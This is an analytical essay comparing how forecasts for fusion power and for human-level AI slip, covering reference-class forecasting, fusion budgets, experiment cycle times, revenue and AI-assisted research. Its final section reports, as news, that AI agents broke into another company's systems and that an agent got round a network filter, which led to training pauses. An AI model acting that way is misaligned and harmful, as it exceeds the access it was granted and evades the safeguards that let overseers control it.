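Leading figures have sometimes dismissed a technology just before it arrived. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any flying machine except the balloon. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take mathematicians and mechanics one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright later recalled that in 1901, when he was freshly disappointed in his work on the problem, he told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, an estimate that was 48 years too long.

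Nuclear fission surprised even leading atomic physicists. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from transforming atoms "moonshine". Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938. Enrico Fermi at first gave a chain reaction perhaps a 10 per cent chance, but he ran the first reactor in December 1942. A small American reactor generated electricity in 1951, 18 years after Rutherford's remark.

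Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Firing particles at nuclei one at a time used far more energy than it released. Fission provided a method he had not considered, in which each reaction could set off the next. No list of remaining tasks from 1933 would have given the right date, because the discovery of fission made most of those tasks unnecessary.

These remarks are famous for being wrong, so they are not a fair sample. They show that even the best-informed person can predict a date decades later than the actual one, an error that project data rarely contain.

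Forecasts for projects and technologies may err differently because a project has to wait for its slowest part, whereas a technology arrives when any team succeeds by any method. A planner who forgets some of the work will usually predict too early a date. Someone forecasting a whole technology can make the same mistake, but may also overlook a shortcut that someone else finds and so predict too late a date. ITER is a project, while fusion power as a whole and human-level AI are technologies that several rival teams are pursuing.

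### Reference-class forecasting

In the early 2000s, Flyvbjerg developed Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a practical method called reference-class forecasting. The planner finds finished projects similar to the new one and works out how far their costs or durations exceeded the estimates, and how often each size of overrun occurred. The planner then raises the new estimate by an amount, called an uplift, that reduces the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level.

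The British government adopted the method for transport in 2004. Its first guidance gave these uplifts.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

The first project to use them was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added about 25 per cent for surprises, which made roughly £320 million. For an even chance of staying within budget, the guidance implied

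£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million,

and for an 80 per cent chance, £255 million × 1.57, or £400 million. The promoters' allowance had looked generous, but it was too small to give even odds. The city eventually built a different and shorter route. It cost £776 million and opened in 2014, about three years late, so even the larger uplift would probably have been too small.

The method can be used without knowing why estimates are too low, because past overruns include the effects of optimism, deceit, hidden rework and selection, and the uplift corrects for all of them. It stops working if planners respond by lowering their basic estimates, knowing that someone will raise them.

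Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives in 2016, using data from real projects. One alternative simulates a project many times with random delays, and the other extrapolates from its progress so far. Reference-class forecasting gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration. Jung Eun Park reported in 2021 that overruns on British roads were much smaller after the government introduced uplifts. Part of that improvement is automatic, because a higher estimate is harder to exceed. If costs also rose to fill the larger budgets, the smaller overruns do not show that the estimates became more accurate.

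For a technology without precedent, the hard part is choosing which past projects to compare it with. A fusion plant would be a nuclear installation, and nuclear power projects exceed their budgets by 120 per cent on average. At that rate, a hypothetical plant estimated at $5 billion would cost $11 billion. But several companies plan to build small, identical machines in factories, and they could argue that solar power is the better comparison. Solar projects exceed their budgets by 1 per cent on average, which would add only $50 million. Nuclear and solar projects both use technologies that already worked, so their overruns do not reflect the risk that a fusion plant never produces net electricity.

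Forecasts for AI also depend on the choice of reference class. Davidson's four reference classes for AGI gave very different starting probabilities. A forecaster can justify a late date by comparing AGI to grand ambitions that failed, or an early date by comparing it to computing, where people forecast well and progress has been fast.

Planners can choose a comparison class by measurable features instead of by type of project. RAND's formula is based on how much of a plant is unproven and how well its engineers have defined it, not on whether it makes petrol or fertiliser. In the first fusion plant, the plasma chamber, the blanket and the fuel system would all be new to commercial use. The plants RAND studied mostly combined new steps with familiar ones, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate beyond them to apply the formula to fusion. A second fusion plant would be much easier to forecast,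 because its planners could compare it with the first.

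## Money, build times and early revenue in fusion and AI

Surveyed AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Since 1955, forecasters have rarely put the first fusion plant less than ten years away. Many fusion physicists blame the delays on a shortage of money, and they can cite an official plan that gave a cost for each target date.

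### The 1976 plan

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five levels of spending, called Logics, and for four of them gives a year in which a demonstration plant could start. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the plant's first year.

| Spending level | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Highest annual budget |
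|---|---|---|---|
| I: level of effort | perhaps never | – | – |
| II: moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | over $2 billion |

A slow programme would not have been cheap. Logic IV would have cost $1.5 billion less than Logic II and produced a plant 12 years sooner, because running the laboratories for 28 years costs more than running them harder for 16. Logic V would have cost the most because it included more machines in parallel.

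Logic I would have kept research going without expanding it. At that pace, the planners wrote, a practical fusion system "might never be built". A chart that has circulated online for years labels this funding level "fusion never" and compares it with actual American spending. All-geo, a geoscience blog, puts the "never" level at $1 billion a year and quotes a remark that the country spent about that much, close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there". An anonymous plasma physicist, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), puts actual spending below the "never" level.

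*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lists the budget for each year. Its price index converts the budgets into millions of 1978 dollars, the unit used in the plan.

| Fiscal year | Actual magnetic fusion budget | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 332 | 303 | 410 |
| 1981 | 305 | 386 | 648 |
| 1985 | 279 | 415 | 686 |
| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 |
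| 1995 | 166 | 600 | 1,041 |
| 1998 | 105 | 683 | 654 |

The budget kept up with Logic II in 1978 and 1979, fell behind in 1980 and never caught up. From 1978 to 2000 the United States spent about $4.8 billion on magnetic fusion, less than a third of the cost of Logic III. By the late 1990s the annual budget was about a third of its 1978 level. The chart's "never" label is therefore fair for those years, although it is stronger than what the planners wrote.

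### Whether money explains the delay

Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee that wrote the plan, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that Congress adopted the plan's goal in the 1980 law just as the energy crisis was ending, and that the government never carried out the law's provisions. No large American magnetic machine followed TFTR, the Princeton tokamak. In 1990 a government panel set a new target of 2025 for the demonstration plant. The panel assumed that the budget would nearly double by 1996 and that the country would build a compact machine to reach ignition, but neither happened.

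The official target moved from 1998, Logic III's date, to 2025, the panel's date. That is a slip of 27 years in 14 years, or 1.9 years per year. Over the same period the programme received about two-fifths of the money that Logic III required. The planners had said in advance that less money would mean a later date, so they had predicted some of this slippage.

Paz-Soldan points out that fusion funding roughly followed the price of oil, sometimes after a delay. Spending grew sixfold in real terms between 1973 and 1977 and collapsed in the late 1980s. Rowberg read 42 years of committee reports for *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000) and found that Congress kept praising the goal of fusion energy whether it raised or cut the budget. For 1996, Congress gave the programme 40 per cent less than the Department of Energy had requested. It then had TFTR shut down, and in 1998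 it withdrew the United States from ITER, which the country rejoined in 2003.

The cuts also help explain why work on the engineering problems of a fusion plant was delayed so long. The 1976 planners listed 21 areas of work, four in physics and 17 in engineering, including the blanket, tritium and materials. Logic III included a $500 million reactor for testing materials and components, due in 1988, which nobody built. In the 1990s, according to Dean, White House budget officials proposed removing all remaining engineering from the fusion budget.

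The condition attached to the 1976 dates was not met, but the plan itself gives good reasons to doubt those dates. At Logic III's level of spending, the planners expected a tokamak plant in 1998 if research went as they assumed, in 1995 if it went better and in 2005 if it went worse. They gave no date if a review in 1979 rated the results poor. Research results alone could therefore move the date by ten years, compared with 15 years for budgets from Logic II to Logic V.

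The schedule also left little time to learn from each machine before starting the next. In the reference case, engineers would build an ignition machine from 1979 to 1985 and an experimental power reactor from 1985 to 1991, then start the demonstration plant in 1991. Work on the ignition machine would have begun before physicists found, around 1980, that strong heating made confinement worse, and before they accidentally discovered the high-confinement mode in 1982. With full funding, the United States might have finished a machine in 1985 that could not reach ignition.

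TFTR is a small test of the plan's dates, because Congress did fund it. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982. That delay of a year and a half is modest for a new machine, but TFTR was the first and easiest step, and engineers had already begun work on it.

Laser fusion is a better test of whether money makes predicted dates accurate, since it had the funding that magnetic fusion lacked. The weapons programme's spending on it rose from $177 million in 1995 to $475 million in 2000, about twice the magnetic budget. The National Ignition Facility still opened six years late and achieved ignition 12 years after its first target date, though no magnetic machine has ignited at all. The funding did not make the dates accurate, but it kept the work going long enough for the physicists to learn from a failure.

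ITER's members committed by treaty in 2006 to pay for it, but its start has still slipped to 2034, partly because of faulty parts and optimistic planning. The treaty also does not fully guarantee the money. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows the American contribution falling from $200 million in 2025 to a requested $77.5 million in 2027.

The "fusion never" chart also covers only the American effort, which the planners estimated was about a third of the global total in working years. American budget cuts can't explain why no other country built a plant, although other governments had their own reasons for spending less when oil was cheap.

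Sceptics still dispute whether money could buy a fusion plant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued after NIF's success that nobody yet knew whether controlled fusion could do useful work on Earth. A shortage of money is enough to explain why the United States had no demonstration plant in 1998, but it does not explain why government-funded machines ran late.

### Private fusion money and AI spending

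Private investors have since supplied much of the funding that governments did not. According to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, out of $14.24 billion over six years. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised the most, at $863 million. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that investment was 70 per cent higher than the year before and that the industry employs more than 16,000 people.

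Prices have risen four- or fivefold since 1978, depending on the index, so the year's private funding is worth about $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion in 1978 dollars. That is close to the highest annual budget in Logic III. But Logic III was one programme with a planned sequence of machines, whereas the trade body behind these figures surveyed 56 companies, many of which are duplicating each other's work while pursuing different designs. Spreading the money across several designs improves the chance that at least one succeeds, but it leaves each company with less to spend.

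The United States government gave fusion energy research $806 million in 2026, about 50–60% of what it spent in 1978, adjusted for inflation, and has requested $755 million for 2027. It is also setting up a separate Office of Fusion, and the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $10 million for the office's staff and running costs.

More money has not yet stopped the slippage. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer reported that in 2022 Commonwealth planned to finish building its SPARC tokamak in 2025, and the company now expects first plasma by 2027. If those are roughly the same event, the date has slipped two years in about four, or about 0.5 years per year. That is slower than fusion's historical rate of about 0.9, but one machine is not enough to establish a trend.

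AI companies spend on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* adds up the four companies' investment plans after the first quarter of the year, and Amazon and Google's parent company later raised theirs. All of Logic III, from 1978 to a working plant, would cost $62 billion to $78 billion at today's prices, which the four companies plan to spend in four to six weeks. Most of their money pays for computers that serve customers, so it is not a research budget like fusion's, but the same kinds of chip also run experiments and train new models.

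The comparison does not show that $725 billion would deliver fusion by 2030. More money lets a fusion programme do more work in parallel, but only some of the work can be done that way. Even under Logic V, in which the planners assumed that the government would grant every reasonable request immediately, the programme needed 12 years from 1978.

### How long one experiment takes

An unforeseen problem costs a project roughly the time it takes to build and run the experiment that solves it. If forecasters plan for n large experiments in a row, each lasting b years, and the work needs n + k, the date slips by

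k × b years.

Bringing another fusion machine into operation takes between about six and 33 years. TFTR took more than six years from its first construction money to its first plasma. SPARC will have taken about six years if it starts in 2027. ITER is much larger than SPARC. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and plan to run the machine on deuterium and tritium in 2039, 33 years later.

AI companies can release a new model every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with several other models in between. If a company finds that a model cannot do something and needs two more six-month rounds of training to fix it, the predicted date slips by a year. A similar mistake would delay a fusion programme by twenty years if it had to build two more machines that took ten years each.

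AI forecasters can misjudge the work as badly as fusion forecasters do. In both examples, the forecast left out two experiments. But a mistake about AI causes a shorter delay, and the forecaster finds out within a year or two and can correct the next forecast. A fusion physicist may retire before ITER shows whether the design was right.

Fusion experiments are quick once the machine exists. NIF can fire about once a day, and its physicists raised the energy released almost eightfold in the six months to August 2021. Progress on a finished machine can be as fast as in AI until the physicists have learned what they can from it. They then need a new machine, and tokamak research has been at that stage since the 1990s.

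The difference between the two fields may narrow. Training a larger AI model can require a new data centre, which takes a year or more to build, and getting power to it may take longer. In fusion, stronger superconducting magnets allow companies such as Commonwealth to aim for the same gain as ITER with a machine that the Astral Codex Ten reviewer expected to cost a tenth as much.

### What partial success earns

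A fusion plant whose plasma reaches only half the gain it needs would consume all the electricity it makes and have none left to sell. Fusion companies therefore have to raise money from governments or investors until the last major step succeeds.

The planners of 1976 tried to get round this by listing other possible uses for a fusion machine, such as producing hydrogen or fuel for fission reactors and making nuclear waste less dangerous. Some of these need less gain than a power station. A few companies now earn money from magnets or from neutrons for industry and medicine, but these markets are tiny compared with the cost of a reactor.

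An AI model that fails often can still be worth paying for, because the user can check its work or give it only tasks it does well. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024, when the best models could do only about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, by Todd's count. Each improvement brings in more customers, who help pay for the next one. Fusion has never had this cycle. Its only customers were governments, which lost interest when oil became cheap.

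Revenue also makes AI companies less dependent on any particular forecast of human-level AI. People will still buy coding assistants if human-level AI turns out to be 40 years away, but a fusion company whose plant is that far off will run out of money.

The design of a technology affects how quickly it improves after the first sale. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020) sorts energy technologies by how complex their designs are and how much each installation must be customized. Solar panels are simple and standard, so a factory can change the design, make a million panels and soon see whether the change helped. Wind turbines are in between. Nuclear power stations are complex and usually adapted to their sites, so their builders learn slowly. Arnulf Grubler showed in 2010 that each new generation of French reactors cost more than the last as the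 country gained experience.

A fusion plant would be at the complex end, since its magnets, blanket and heating systems all constrain one another. Building it in a factory would make the plants more alike without making any one of them simpler. How much this matters depends on the experience rate, r, the fraction by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. To halve the cost of the first plant, companies need to build

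N = 2^(ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r)) plants.

At solar's rate of 20 per cent, N is about 9. At 10 per cent it is 96, and at 5 per cent it is nearly 12,000, more than 25 times the number of fission reactors now running. Nobody can measure fusion's rate until several plants exist, but a forecaster who uses solar's figure ignores most of the difficulty. If fusion's rate is low, its electricity could remain too expensive to sell widely for decades after a demonstration plant in the 2030s.

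Like solar power, AI can be expanded by replication. A data centre contains thousands of nearly identical chips, and a company that has trained a good model can copy it for every customer.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike a fusion plasma, AI can also do some of the work of improving its own technology. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, compared with under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate.

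A large share of the work does not translate into an equal gain in speed. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/k).

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time, the remaining human work would limit the overall speed-up to 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. The two figures can be consistent, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

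Something similar seems to happen in software generally. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Those numbers fit the formula if coding is a little over a third of the work of producing a release.

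Open-ended research is even harder to hand over to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

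AI would have to keep making research faster to move dates earlier year after year, because a single increase in speed moves them only once. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026. The index may lag behind changes inside the companies, because the models it measures went into training months earlier.

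Research can also become harder as a field advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research also becomes harder, some of the research effort that AI adds will be needed just to maintain the present pace.

### What could still delay AI

The advantages that brought AI's dates closer are not permanent. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is 77 per cent above the previous year's. If it continued to grow at that rate, it would reach

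$725 billion × 1.77⁴ = $7.1 trillion

in 2030, more than a fifth of the present American economy. Investment growth will have to slow well before then. In the model of growing speed described earlier, predicted dates move earlier when research accelerates fast enough to outweigh newly discovered work. Slower growth in computing power would remove part of that acceleration, and AI's dates could begin to slip without any researcher having made a new mistake.

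Chips and electricity may limit AI sooner than money does. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the biggest site at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

Customers may also adopt AI too slowly to justify the investment. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is about a seventh of what the four larger companies plan to invest. The four have other income, but if AI revenue disappoints, investors could withdraw,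 as governments did from fusion in the 1980s.

In 2026 AI companies began to stop work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) described a pause of several weeks in some of Anthropic's riskier training. In September, after an agent got round a network filter, OpenAI halted much of the remaining work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

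While all work is stopped, the remaining time stays the same, so the predicted date slips by as long as the stop lasts. A complete two-week stop therefore delays the date by about 0.04 years, too little to notice in a forecast for the 2030s or 2040s. A pause matters more for the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A six-month pause alone could move that event into 2028.

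Their forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, which they can no more control than the fusion planners of 1976 could control their budget. The fusion planners published a date for each level of spending, so readers can see what they expected to happen with less money. AI forecasters could likewise publish dates for a six-month pause, a two-year pause and a chip shortage, which would make their forecasts easier to score whatever governments and companies decide.

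A pause in AI would probably also be easier to reverse than one in fusion. A company that stops training keeps its chips, its code and most of its staff, and could resume within days. When Congress cut the fusion budget, the United States closed its largest tokamak and lost engineers who knew how to build another. Even after the money was restored, a new machine still took years to build.
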